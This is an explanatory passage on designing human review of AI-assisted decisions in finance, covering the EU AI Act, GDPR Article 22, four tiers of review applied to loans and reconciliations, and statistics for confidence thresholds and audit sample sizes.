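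The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, in which software recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned people, the stadium may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is stricter than ordinary dual approval. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo. EU or national lawmakers can also waive it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Such waivers could exclude many of the cases in which a false match does the most harm.

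These duties do not apply yet because the EU amended the Act in the summer of 2026 and postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Annex III systems, including credit scoring, must comply from 2 December 2027, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026). For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Morgan Lewis' *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026) attributes the delay largely to slow work on technical standards, including those on human oversight. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies in the meantime, so European lenders need to consider their human reviewers before December 2027.

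### A loan refusal that passes one test and fails the other

Internal control is meant to help an organisation meet its objectives, while the laws in this section protect the person a decision affects. Radical Compliance's *Keeping Humans in the AI Loop*, a commentary for compliance officers and auditors, takes the organisation's perspective when it recommends automating as much as possible with enough oversight to stop processes from going wrong. A process can meet that standard and still treat a particular person badly.

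Suppose a nurse in an EU country applies to her bank for a €15,000 loan. The bank's model gives her a score of 540, and bank policy is to refuse anyone below 600. Her score is low because her credit file contains an unpaid debt that belongs to another woman with the same name.

An analyst checks every refusal before the letter goes out. She confirms that the score is below 600, that the bank used the approved version of the model, and that the file contains all the required documents. Then she signs the record. She can send a file back if somebody skipped a step, but she has no authority to grant a loan, and her instructions don't include looking at the debts behind the score.

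This is a reasonable control over the bank's lending policy. The analyst is competent to do the check, she performs it every time, and an auditor could repeat it from her records. The decision to refuse the nurse passes the check because the bank applied its policy correctly to the file it had.

The bank also has little financial reason to look further. It loses perhaps €1,500 in interest if it wrongly refuses the nurse, but could lose almost €15,000 if it lends to someone who never repays. A bank that assigns reviewers according to its own losses will therefore concentrate them on approvals. Even if 10 of its 1,000 refusals each month denied people loans they should have got, the bank would lose only €15,000 in interest, which is nowhere near material for a large bank.

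Under Article 22, the analyst's check almost certainly isn't meaningful human involvement, because she can't change the outcome and doesn't consider the nurse's circumstances, so the decision counts as solely automated. The bank might still be able to justify it under the contract exception, but it would have to let the nurse obtain human intervention and contest the refusal. If it offers her neither because an analyst has already reviewed her case, it breaks the law. A British bank could automate the refusal more easily, but it would make the same mistake if it withheld the safeguards because the analyst had signed the refusal.

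DLA Piper describes this kind of arrangement, in which a governance document keeps a person "in the loop" but the process gives that person little time, information or authority. One way to detect it is to measure what reviewers change. A checklist in EDPS (2026) suggests tracking how many errors reviewers detect and how often they override the system. At the nurse's bank, the override rate would be zero, because nobody who reviews a refusal is allowed to reverse it.

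In a review that satisfied the law, a loan officer who can approve the loan would look at the debts in the file and ask the nurse about them. She would tell him that one is not hers, and he would see that the date of birth on it is wrong and have her score recalculated without it. If the bank did this before refusing her, the decision would probably not be solely automated. The bank could also do it afterwards at her request, as a safeguard on an automated decision that the law allows.

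Compliance with the law is one of COSO's three kinds of objectives, so a bank that follows the framework needs a control to ensure it meets Article 22 as well as one to ensure it follows its lending policy. The analyst's check covers only the lending policy, but the bank mistakenly counts it as both controls.

The process can also fail in the opposite way. If the loan officer listens to the nurse, believes her and approves the loan without recording why, she has had a fair hearing, but the bank's auditors can't tell whether he corrected an error or did a friend a favour.

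## How do the requirements map onto tiers of review?

COSO does not prescribe tiers of human review, and most other standards and laws also leave the depth of review to the organisation. The following scale is therefore an interpretation. It turns COSO's request for checking in proportion to risk into four arrangements that a company can assign to particular decisions:

- Tier 1: Software acts, and people check a sample afterwards.
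- Tier 2: Software acts on ordinary items, and a person decides the exceptions.
- Tier 3: A person approves every item before it takes effect.
- Tier 4: A person decides, with software at most as an aid, and a second person approves independently.

A company with three tiers, or none, could follow COSO equally well if it could explain why each decision gets the checking it does.

### Three meanings of tiering

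Companies use "tiering" for approving uses of AI, routing individual decisions, and layering assurance. They can do any one of these without the others.

Before launch, a committee rates each proposed use by risk, and riskier uses need more testing and stricter approval. According to KPMG, most chief accounting officers now organise their controls this way, and many finance departments have set up their own committees because company-wide programmes have not kept pace. US federal agencies do something similar under a memo (M-25-21) from the White House budget office, OMB, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. These include, according to the government technology news site FedScoop, testing before launch, an impact assessment, training for users and, where appropriate, timely human review for the people a decision affects.

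Routing happens while the system runs. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build AI agents, describes three common patterns. An agent may pause for approval before each consequential action (Tier 3), act and then present the result for inspection (roughly Tier 1), or run by itself until a warning sign such as low confidence stops it (Tier 2).

In layered assurance, as in the Three Lines Model, different people check the system, some closer to individual decisions than others. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a system that transcribes what applicants say and evaluates them, but makes more transcription errors for some applicants than for others. The person handling an application can ignore the evaluation and assess the applicant independently. People who monitor the whole system can stop the evaluation module and warn the others. Compliance staff can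 stop it too, and suggest how to make it fairer.

Approving a tool and routing its outputs for review are separate decisions. KPMG's finance leaders vary the approval requirements by risk but want a human in the loop for almost all uses, so a risky tool and a harmless one may get much the same review once they are running. The company that ordered the chairs might do the opposite. Suppose its accounting software comes with a queue for low-confidence matches, and the payables staff switch it on without asking anyone. The software then routes every match, but no committee has considered whether the company should use it. Internal audit could test payments once a year under either arrangement, or at a company where a clerk approves everything by hand.

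The four review tiers describe how thoroughly people check a given kind of decision. Managers assign a tier to each kind before launch, and routing rules then move individual decisions to a higher tier where necessary. An auditor who hears that a company has "tiered oversight" needs to find out whether it has assigned tiers, routing rules, or both.

### What each tier involves

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
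|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable decisions | Frequent, small and easy to undo | Frequent, with doubtful cases that software can usually recognise | Harmful or hard to undo if wrong | Material judgements, or decisions that invite fraud |
| Who reviews | Someone who did not configure the software | Trained staff who work through a queue | Someone competent in the subject | A decision-maker and an independent approver |
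| When | Afterwards, on a schedule | Before an exception takes effect; afterwards for a sample of the rest | Before any item takes effect | Before any item takes effect |
| Authority | Reverse errors and have the process stopped | Accept, change or reject each exception | Accept, change or reject every item | Decide regardless of the software; the approver can refuse |
| Record | The sample, how staff chose it, and the errors they found | Why the item was an exception, what the reviewer examined, and the decision | What the reviewer examined and changed, with a name and date | Both people's evidence and reasons, and any AI draft |
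| Reasons to move up | Too many errors in the sample | A large amount, a conflict of interest or a vulnerable customer | A disputed judgement or a sign of fraud | None |
| Reasons to move down | None | A long record of few errors, even among the exceptions | Evidence that software can pick out the doubtful items | Evidence that the decision no longer needs two independent judgements |

Tier 2 includes the sampling from Tier 1 because an error the software is confident about never reaches the queue.

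A Tier 3 reviewer starts with the software's answer and tests it against the evidence, whereas a Tier 4 decision-maker starts with the evidence. The Tier 4 approver reviews that evidence as well as the decision, because reading only the first person's conclusion would not give the company a second independent opinion.

Deeper review should also leave a fuller record. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) sets out a design for AI agents that help security teams. An agent can look up known signs of an attack without approval, but it needs an analyst's countersignature to take reversible steps to contain one. Steps that affect customers or are hard to reverse need approval from a named person, who also records the reasons.

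The software's settings alone don't show which tier a process is on. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a 2026 working draft by Hsu (a former acting head of the OCC), Bankhwal and colleagues, classifies AI agents partly by their approval logs. If reviewers take time over proposals, edit some and reject others, their approvals count as oversight. If they accept everything by reflex, the paper places the agent at a less supervised level, even if its settings require approval. By the same reasoning, a process is not on Tier 3 if a clerk approves 400 payments in ten minutes, one every 1.5 seconds.

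Individual items should move up to stricter review automatically, but whole classes of decisions should move down slowly. An unnecessary move up takes a reviewer a few minutes, whereas an unjustified move down can let an error through. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) describes software that assigns each decision to one of four levels (auto, spot check, gate and hold) and can raise the default level but never lower it. Seck evaluated the software on only 11 appeals against refusals to authorise medical treatment, so the paper illustrates the idea but is weak evidence that it works. Before moving a class of decisions down, a company should have both approval from several people and evidence of accuracy, as COSO's reconciliation example requires for a change to the posting threshold.

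### Choosing a tier

COSO names three factors: the effect of errors, the speed at which harm spreads, and the difficulty of detection. It doesn't explain how to combine them. One workable procedure adds reversibility and the law:

1. Describe the decision by what will happen if nobody intervenes. "The AI reads an invoice" is too vague. "The company pays the amount that the AI read" shows what could go wrong.
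2. Find the legal minimum. If the law requires a person to make or approve the decision, the minimum is Tier 3. If it also requires a second person to confirm it independently, the minimum is Tier 4. If it requires neither, the minimum is Tier 1.
3. Consider the effect of one error and whether anyone could undo it. If the harm would be serious and permanent, start at Tier 3. Otherwise, start at Tier 1.
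4. Compare the speed of harm with the time between checks. If errors could do serious damage before anyone looks at the next sample, check more often, limit how much the software can do in a day, or move up.
5. Ask who could detect an error. If software can flag most doubtful items, Tier 2 is better than Tier 1. If important errors would escape both the software and a sample, a person has to examine every item (Tier 3). If even a careful reviewer couldn't see the error by checking the software's answer, somebody has to work from the evidence and somebody else has to check that work (Tier 4).
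6. Use the higher of the tier that the risks suggest and the legal minimum.

If R is the tier from steps 3 to 5 and L is the legal minimum, the decision goes on the higher of the two. For example, a decision with R = 1 and L = 3 goes on Tier 3. Averaging them would put it on Tier 2, which would break the law. Even when the risk score is low, only the law's own rules can lower the legal minimum, as when a Canadian department's safeguards bring a system down from level III to level II.

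Reversibility depends more on the action than on the software's capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) contrasts an agent that saves changes to source code, which people can restore to an earlier version, with one that runs an industrial chemical process. Hsu and colleagues grade 12 classes of action largely by reversibility, from reading data to moving funds and creating further agents. Judging by actions alone, they consider a fully autonomous agent that can only read data less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, but they add that access to sensitive data can raise the risk considerably.

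The procedure works best for single actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that nobody can approve every action of an agent that plans and acts across a long task. A company could let such an agent gather documents on Tier 1 but require approval before it sends money.

Some decisions must be made too quickly for a higher tier of review. A bank must accept or decline a card payment within milliseconds, so no person can approve it first. The bank can still restrict what the software may do and test what happens when it fails. Hsu and colleagues think a well-designed system of this kind may be safer than one that relies on an unreliable person to take over.

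### How COSO's demands fit the tiers

In the table below, "explicit" means the source describes the arrangement in the cell, and "inferred" means the match depends on interpretation. No source refers to these four tiers, so the choice of row is always an inference.

| Tier | COSO's demand | COSO's example | Comparable standard or law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explicit: people review the quality of a sample of transactions | Inferred: software records expected expenses, and staff compare expected and actual figures at month-end instead of sampling entries | Inferred: Canada's levels I and II require no person in individual decisions; the sampling is an addition |
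| 2 | Explicit: exceptions go to a person with clear context | Explicit: the reconciliation agent posts confident matches and queues the rest | Inferred: the OCC's "human on the loop" monitors the system and can step in, but does not necessarily decide a queue |
| 3 | Explicit: qualified reviewers check all material outputs that involve judgement | Explicit: a reviewer confirms each extracted contract clause before anyone bases a legal decision on it | Explicit: the OCC's "human in the loop" approves an output or action before it takes effect |
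| 4 | Inferred: people make significant decisions separately from the AI's assistance; the second approver is an addition | Inferred: staff at the Judge Mint Company estimate bad debts and the controller judges the result, but COSO doesn't say that the controller forms a separate view | Inferred: the EU AI Act will require two people to verify a biometric match separately, but software proposes the match |

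For everyday transactions, Tier 4 has the weakest support in COSO's guidance, because the guidance recommends several approvers mainly for changes to settings. A company that requires two independent people for an ordinary payment is applying the older principles of dual approval and segregation of duties.

### Published schemes

The accounting firm Crowe has a scheme for AI in financial reporting that resembles the first three tiers. Elggren, Qiu and Norton (2026), in *AI for ICFR*, rank uses by their effect on the financial statements, the degree of judgement, the level of automation, and the reliability of the data going in and coming out. They number the tiers with the highest risk first:

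- Crowe's Tier 1 (high risk) includes manual journal entries, fair value estimates and forecasts. A person reviews and approves the output before use.
- Crowe's Tier 2 (moderate risk) includes reconciliations and account analysis. People monitor the process and step in on exceptions.
- Crowe's Tier 3 (low risk) includes data extraction and help with classifying matches. The AI works within set rules, and people review its output periodically.

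The controls are cumulative. Every use needs change management, logging, approval and checks for drift. Moderate uses also need sampling, monitoring of the exception rate and periodic reassessment, and high-risk uses add real-time review. Elggren and colleagues also describe how the audit evidence depends on the person's role. Where a person approves outputs, an auditor would look for sign-offs, repeated work or other corroboration. Where people only monitor an automated process, the auditor would look for exception logs, the history of changes to thresholds, and evidence that staff dealt with alerts in time.

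The reversed numbering could cause mistakes. If a manager reads "Tier 1" in a register that follows Crowe's scheme and applies the scale used here, a fair value estimate would get only a sample check. A company should write out what each tier requires wherever it uses the number.

Deloitte advises companies to fit human involvement, including review, approval and segregation of duties, to each use, and it recommends no set number of tiers. This avoids forcing an unusual case into a standard category, but a company with 200 uses would need 200 justifications, and its auditors would find them harder to compare. Tiers give a company a default level of review, which it can depart from when it has a reason.

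*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes a matrix for any sector that sets the level of human oversight by the influence of the system's output on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision. It assesses consequence by severity, probability and whether anyone could detect the error before it does harm, which is close to COSO's factors. When influence and consequence are both high, a "human in command" makes the decision with the AI only as support. At medium to medium-high risk, a person approves outputs, and at low to medium risk, a person supervises. Medium risk falls into both of the last two groups, so an organisation still has to choose between them. The paper illustrates the matrix with three scenarios but does not test whether it prevents errors.

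These schemes also classify different things:

| Scheme | What it classifies | Levels, from most to least human control |
|---|---|---|
| Elggren and colleagues | Uses of AI in financial reporting | Tier 1, Tier 2, Tier 3 |
| Kandikatla and Radeljić | Uses of AI in any sector | Human in command, human in the loop, human on the loop |
| Hsu and colleagues | The autonomy of an AI agent in operation | T0 (cannot act) to T4 (acts without approval at the time) |
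| Cybersecurity runtime architecture | Single actions by an agent | Tier 3, Tier 2, Tier 1 |
| Seck | Single decisions | Hold, gate, spot check, auto |

### Four uses on the scale

**Reconciling intercompany balances** belongs in Tier 2. Companies in the same group buy from and sell to each other, and the group has to remove these transactions from its combined accounts. If the German subsidiary records a sale of €50,000, the American one should record a purchase of the same value in dollars. A wrong match rarely costs the group any cash, and staff can usually reverse it before the group publishes its accounts. Software can recognise most doubtful pairs because the amounts or dates differ. Tier 1 is not enough because somebody still has to find out which subsidiary made the mistake, while Tier 3 would have people approve thousands of pairs that agree.

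Emett and colleagues describe a shared services centre where a wrong currency setting sent multiple matches to the exception queue and delayed the month-end close by two days. The centre added an automatic check of exchange rates each morning and a dashboard for the controller. Tier 2 works only if people can clear the queue in time. The centre should also redo a sample of the matches that pass, since a wrong rate could make unrelated amounts appear to agree.

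**Invoice data extraction belongs in Tier 2, with exceptions for some fields.** Elggren and colleagues consider data extraction low-risk, while Emett and colleagues rate it "moderate" in their example of an inventory entry. They suggest confidence thresholds, human review of new templates, monthly accuracy samples and time limits for clearing the exception queue, which together amount to Tier 2 with some sampling.

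A company could justify Tier 1 for fields that a later control checks. If the AI misreads a $30,000 total as $80,000, the three-way match will block the invoice. But the match does not compare bank account numbers, so a misread number could send the payment to the wrong account. Any new or changed account number belongs in Tier 3, regardless of the AI's confidence.

New templates need extra attention too. In another of COSO's examples, an AI tool misread the unfamiliar wording in a supplier's new contract template as "no discount". That is a normal answer, so a reviewer who saw only the extracted field would have no reason to question it. The team began flagging new templates automatically and checking accuracy for all active suppliers every quarter.

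Drafting a credit-loss estimate, which predicts how much customer debt will go unpaid, is a Tier 4 task. Nobody can check the estimate against a correct figure when it is made, and an error may not show up for months. Suppose customers owe the chair-buying company $9 million, and an AI drafts an estimate that 2% of it, or $180,000, will go unpaid. A reviewer who knows that last year's figure was also 2% could easily approve it.

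If the assistant controller starts from the customer accounts instead, she might find that a customer who owes $400,000 has just gone bankrupt. She expects most of it to go unpaid and estimates the total loss at $520,000. The $340,000 difference exceeds the company's $300,000 materiality threshold, so the controller examines the same evidence before approving her estimate. The AI can still gather the payment histories and draft the explanation.

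Crowe's scheme would require only one person's approval (Tier 3), which may be enough if the possible loss is small. Tier 4 is justified here because the estimate is material and a bad input can go unnoticed in a draft. For example, Emett and colleagues describe a cash flow forecast that was wrong because the AI had used payment terms from an outdated customer contract. A reviewer would not have found this error by reading the forecast alone.

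**Refusing a loan** falls under Tier 3. The law sets the minimum, which varies from place to place. A UK bank can automate most refusals if it offers the required safeguards, while an EU bank needs one of the GDPR's exceptions to do so.

Even where the law allows automatic refusals, there is a good case for Tier 3, because the bank can rarely detect a wrongful refusal. Missed payments eventually reveal a wrongly approved loan, but the bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Meanwhile, the applicant may lose the home or car she needed the money for.

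Kandikatla and Radeljić also rate loan decisions as high-risk. They want a loan officer to consider circumstances such as a recent job change and make the final decision. Elsewhere in the paper, they place credit approval one level lower and have a person validate the AI's output. In either case, the reviewer must be able to grant the loan. A bank might put approvals of small loans on Tier 2 and refusals on Tier 3, so one model can serve both tiers.

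### Keeping the tiers up to date

Managers choose a tier according to how a system works at the time. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) objects that organisations constantly reconfigure, combine and repurpose AI systems, so a low-risk system can become high-risk as part of a longer process. For example, an invoice reader might start on Tier 1 because a clerk checks its results when entering them in the accounts. If somebody later connects it directly to the payment system, the same model is used for a different decision.

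One option is to treat a review tier as valid only until something important changes. Under COSO's Principle 9, Emett and colleagues ask companies to reassess risk before a significant change affects operations, including changes by vendors. Hsu and colleagues give each assessment an expiry date and a list of changes that would void it, including a new use, a more consequential type of action, the loss of a critical control, and a model change that could alter the agent's tested behaviour. They also suggest that an assessment could lapse automatically after a set number of days unless somebody renews it. A company could similarly move a decision up one tier after any listed change, until new tests justify moving it back.

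A better model doesn't automatically justify less review. *Separating Capability from Permission* bases the level of autonomy on how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume. If a vendor releases a more accurate invoice reader, a company using it should still wait for evidence from its own invoices before checking fewer of them.

Some changes happen without notice, so companies also need to monitor results. In one of COSO's examples, a company retrains a forecasting model or restores the earlier version if the model's errors exceed the tolerance for two periods in a row. In another, staff test a retrained expense-monitoring model alongside the old one, and both the control owner and the reviewers must approve the change. Deloitte suggests watching the percentage of outputs that people override. If clerks usually change 3% of matches and the figure rises to 9% in June, the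 model or the invoices have probably changed. A fall to zero also deserves attention, since it could mean that the model has improved or that the clerks have stopped checking the matches.

### Pressure to classify downwards

Review takes time and money, so staff have a reason to describe their projects as low-risk. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* warns that organisations may split up or rename systems to stay below a regulatory threshold without making them much safer. For example, a payables manager could register a system that matches and pays invoices as two tools, one that "suggests matches" and another that "pays matched invoices". Each sounds harmless, but together they pay suppliers without anyone's approval.

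US government records show how much classification depends on discretion. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an unofficial reconstruction of the data, counts 445 high-impact uses and another 110 that the government presumes to be high-impact but the agency decided were not, about one for every four high-impact uses. Agencies may make such decisions but must track them, FedScoop reports. The figures don't show whether any of the 110 decisions were wrong. Agencies also differed widely in how they approached high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump*.

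Misclassification can also be an honest mistake. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied 78 employees of a large industrial company who used an online tool to classify AI systems under the EU AI Act. The researchers watched 11 of them classify their own projects, and the other 67 used the tool unobserved. Participants had trouble with the legal definitions and the scope of the Act, but clear explanations and practical examples helped considerably.

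Companies can make it harder to move a decision to a lower tier. They can publish a default tier for each common decision, with examples, and let staff choose a higher tier freely but require written reasons for a lower one. Someone who does not benefit from the savings, such as a second-line risk manager, should approve the exception. Reviewers should classify the whole process, from the first input to the final action, so that splitting it into parts does not change its tier. Internal auditors can classify a sample of uses without seeing the original tier, then ask about any differences.

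None of this helps with a tool that nobody has reported. Tools in a central catalogue still need reviewers, and KPMG found that companies often have more trouble staffing the review team than building the catalogue.

That shortage of reviewers is also a reason not to put everything on Tier 3. If the chair company makes two clerks approve every output of every tool, the clerks will have only seconds for each one. Many decisions will then get less scrutiny than on a well-run Tier 2, where the clerks would have time to investigate the exceptions.

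## How are review thresholds and sample sizes set?

A company can set a confidence threshold by working out how many errors an extra hour of review would catch. It can set a sample size by deciding how high an error rate it needs to rule out. COSO gives no figure for either, so the company has to calculate both using ordinary statistics.

Here is an invented example. Software reconciles 20,000 items a month and gives each match a confidence score between 0 and 1. The company knows from past checks how often the matches are wrong:

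| Confidence score | Items a month | Share wrong | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 or more | 16,000 | 0.1% | 16 |
| From 0.90 to 0.98 | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |
| Below 0.90 | 1,000 | 15% | 150 |

A person takes five minutes to review an item and catches 80% of the errors. Items that nobody reviews go straight into the accounts.

### Choosing the threshold

| People review | Hours | Errors caught | Errors left | Extra hours per extra error caught |
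|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 226 | – |
| Items below 0.90 | 83 | 120 | 106 | 0.7 |
| Items below 0.98 | 333 | 168 | 58 | 5.2 |
| Everything | 1,667 | 181 | 45 | 104 |

The last column matters most. With a threshold of 0.98, the first 83 hours of review catch 120 errors and the next 250 hours catch only 48, or one every 5.2 hours. The overall average of two hours per error therefore understates the time needed to catch the later ones.

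Whether those 250 hours are worthwhile depends on the cost of an error. If an hour of review costs $40, each extra error costs about $208 to catch. A company that can usually correct a wrong match later for $100 should keep the threshold at 0.90. If a wrong match typically costs $500, it should raise the threshold to 0.98. Reviewing everything would make sense only if an error cost more than about $4,200, and it would still leave 45 errors, because the reviewers miss one in five.

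### Adding a second reviewer

The company could instead keep the threshold at 0.90 and have a second person review the same 1,000 doubtful items. The first reviewer misses 30 of the 150 errors in those items. The second doesn't know which 30, so he has to check all 1,000, which takes another 83 hours.

Compare three ways of spending those 83 hours:

- A second reviewer who is independent of the first catches 80% of the 30 missed errors. That is 24 errors, at 3.5 hours each.
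- A review of 1,000 random items from the middle group catches 16 errors, at 5.2 hours each.
- A second reviewer who catches only 30% of what the first one missed finds 9 errors, at 9.3 hours each.

A second reviewer is therefore a better use of the time than a higher threshold if they work independently, but not if they mostly repeat the first reviewer's mistakes. The two options are equally good when the second reviewer catches 16 of the 30 errors the first one missed, or 53%.

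Independence in this sense is hard to achieve. The second reviewer may see the first one's approval and relax, or both may look at the same misleading screen. Even if they never communicate, the errors the first reviewer missed are probably harder than average to spot, so the second is likely to catch fewer than 80% of them. The company can improve the second reviewer's chances of catching them by hiding the first decision and providing the source documents.

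### Adding a money limit

These comparisons treat a $40 wrong match and a $400,000 one as equally bad. A dollar limit corrects this by sending every item above a certain amount to a person, whatever its score.

Suppose that 200 of the 16,000 high-confidence items exceed $50,000 and that their average value is $80,000. Reviewing them takes 17 hours a month and catches an error only about once every six months, which is no more errors per hour than reviewing all 16,000 would catch. But because the items are large, the review catches an average of $12,800 in wrong matches a month, or about $770 per hour. If the average item in the middle group is $1,500, reviewing that group catches $72,000 in 250 hours, or about $290 per hour. The loss from a wrong match can be smaller than its value, since staff can often move a receipt to the right invoice, but the comparison holds if losses rise with the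 amounts.

Auditors follow a similar rule. The PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, *AS 2315*, requires them to examine individually any item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling, such as one that could by itself be wrong by as much as they can tolerate in the whole account. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed six large audit firms, all of which required or encouraged their staff to pick out such items.

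The limit, like the controller's threshold for investigating differences, should be well below the material amount, since six wrong matches of $50,000 would total $300,000. It should also apply to the combined total of related items. Otherwise, a customer's $120,000 payment could go unreviewed if it arrived as three receipts of $40,000.

A threshold can also apply to an unexplained difference. KPMG's *AI and automation in financial reporting* (2024) describes a bot that compares a company's bank balance with its books. If the bot can reconcile the two within a set amount, no accountant looks at the account. Otherwise, the bot sends the reconciliation to an accountant to investigate, and the cash manager reviews the result.

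### Checking the confidence scores

To choose a threshold, the company has to measure the error rate at each level of confidence. Scores are calibrated if they match the software's actual accuracy, so that about 95% of the matches with a score of 0.95 are right. If the scores in the example were calibrated, the error rate would be at most 2% in the top group, between 2% and 10% in the middle group, and more than 10% in the bottom group. The invented rates fall within these ranges, though the middle group's rate is at the very edge.

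A company can check calibration as follows:

1. Draw a random sample from each group, say 300 items, including items that the software posted without review.
2. Have staff work out the right match from the bank statement and invoices, without seeing the software's match or score.
3. Compare the number of errors with the number that the scores imply. If the average score in the middle sample is 0.95, the scores imply 15 errors in 300 items. Finding 6 would suggest that the software is too cautious, while finding 45 would mean that it is badly overconfident.
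4. Repeat the comparison for different kinds of items, such as scanned documents or new customers.

The last step can change the choice of threshold. Suppose the middle group consists of 2,800 items from clean electronic files, of which 1% are wrong, and 200 from scans, of which 16% are wrong. The clean files contain 28 errors and the scans 32, so the group's overall error rate is still 2%. Having a person review only the scans takes 17 hours and catches about 26 errors, or 39 minutes per error caught. The company gets more than half the benefit of the higher threshold in a fifteenth of the time. The legal team in COSO's contract case found a similar difference between clean PDFs and faxes.

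Scores can be useful without being calibrated. If matches with a score of 0.95 are right only 90% of the time, staff can treat 0.95 as 0.90 and set the threshold accordingly. But the company does need higher scores to go with fewer errors, and it needs that relationship to remain stable. It should be especially careful with confidence scores that a generative model includes in its answer, because the model generates them in the same way as the rest of the answer.

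Between these checks, a shift in the distribution of scores can give an early warning, and Emett and colleagues suggest watching for one when companies use AI to extract data. In the example, 80% of items score 0.98 or more. If that share fell to 70% in a month, something about the documents or the model would have changed, even if nobody had found any additional errors yet.

### How many items to sample

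With a threshold of 0.90, the software posts 19,000 items a month without anyone reviewing them first. People check a sample of these afterwards and must decide how large it should be.

Suppose that the true error rate is *p*. The chance that one random item is right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* random items are all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The company wants a sample so large that, if the error rate were *p*, there would be at most a 5% chance of finding no errors. The smallest such sample is:

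n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

| Error rate to rule out | Items needed, all correct | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2 |
| 5% | 59 | 5 |
| 1% | 299 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 |

Dividing 3 by the error rate gives nearly the same answers. The formula also works in reverse. If a manager checks 25 items and finds nothing wrong, she has evidence only that the error rate is below about 11%. An 11% error rate among the 16,000 high-confidence items would mean about 1,800 wrong matches a month.

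The total number of items has little effect on the required sample size unless the sample is a large part of the total. Checking 1% of items is therefore a poor rule. A company with 2,000 items would check 20 and a company with 200,000 would check 2,000, although both need to check about 299 to rule out an error rate of 1%.

### Why audit samples are smaller

Companies often borrow their sample sizes from auditors, whose figures are much lower than 299. The *Financial Audit Manual* of GAO (2026), which federal auditors use, has tables for tests of controls and of compliance with the law. An older guide from the inspector general of the US housing department, HUD OIG's *Attribute Sampling* (2011), has a similar table. All the samples below assume that the auditor finds no exceptions:

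| Source | Confidence | Highest tolerable rate | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUD OIG, less important requirements | 90% | 10% | 25 |
| GAO, compliance tests where controls are effective | 80% | 5% | 32 |
| GAO, tests of controls | 90% | 5% | 45 |
| GAO, compliance tests where controls are not effective | 95% | 5% | 58 |
| PCAOB, worked example | "Acceptably low" risk | 5% | 60 |
| HUD OIG, more important requirements | 95% | 5% | 65 |

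Christensen and colleagues calculated sample sizes of 22 to 59 items from the figures large audit firms typically used in 2015. The familiar sample of 25 thus comes from accepting an error rate of up to 10% and a one-in-ten chance of wrongly concluding that the rate is within that limit.

Auditors have two good reasons for using such small samples. First, they have other evidence. GAO generally uses 90% confidence for tests of controls because its auditors also observe the work, question staff and test the account balances directly. Second, they usually count missed steps rather than wrong figures. GAO's example of a deviation is an invoice that no authorised person approved and initialled, and such an invoice may still be correct. The PCAOB notes that deviations at a given rate would ordinarily lead to misstatements at a lower rate.

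Neither reason helps a company that samples the software's matches to find out how many are wrong. Each error it finds is a wrong entry, and the sample may be its only evidence about items that nobody reviewed. The clerk in the earlier example redid 60 of 4,000 matches a month. If all 60 were right, she could rule out error rates above about 5%, but there could still be almost 200 wrong matches a month.

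### What the sample can miss

In the example, the top group's true error rate is 0.1%. A random sample of 299 items from it will contain no errors about 74% of the time, so the company will find at least one error in roughly one month in four, even though the error rate hasn't changed.

The company should decide in advance what it will do if the sample contains an error. According to McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, a textbook copy of a table from the accountants' institute AICPA, a sample of 300 items with no errors supports an error rate of up to 1.0%, but a single error raises that limit to 1.6%. With 500 items, the company can find one error and still support a limit of 1.0%. The larger sample takes 42 hours to review instead of 25, but gives the company a 91% chance of passing.

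Auditors disagree about whether to test more items after finding a deviation. Two of the firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues allowed staff to double the sample and accept the control if they found no further deviations. Another typically did not, because it expected to find more. GAO tells auditors not to evaluate the extra items with its standard tables, and generally to consult a sampling specialist first, because extending the sample gives a bad control another chance to pass. If the true deviation rate is 5%, a sample of 45 will contain no deviations about 10% of the time. If the auditor also accepts the control when a sample with one deviation is followed by 45 clean items, the chance of passing rises to about 12%. One planned extension does little harm, but extending the sample until the result looks acceptable would make the test worthless.

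A small error in the sample may also represent a large amount in total. If the company finds one wrong match of $2,000 among 300 items sampled from a group of 16,000, the best simple estimate is that wrong matches total about $107,000. One audit firm told Christensen and colleagues that its teams sometimes skipped this calculation because the error in the sample was small.

The formula assumes that the reviewer notices every error in the sample. If she catches only 80% of them, the company needs 373 clean items instead of 299 to rule out an error rate of 1%. The formula also assumes random selection, which a spreadsheet can do in seconds. Audit standards also let auditors choose items "haphazardly", meaning without a system, but Christensen and colleagues cite evidence that people struggle to do this without bias.

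A sample of posted matches will not reveal a receipt that the software missed. The PCAOB advises auditors looking for omissions to sample from a source that would include the missing items, which here would be the bank statement.

Ruling out an error rate of 0.1% requires checking 2,995 items and finding no errors. This takes 250 hours, as long as reviewing the whole middle group. A company could spread the work over ten months by checking 300 items a month, provided that the software and the documents stayed much the same. But software with a true error rate of exactly 0.1% has only a 5% chance of processing all 2,995 items without an error, so the true rate has to be considerably below 0.1% for the software to pass reliably.

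### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

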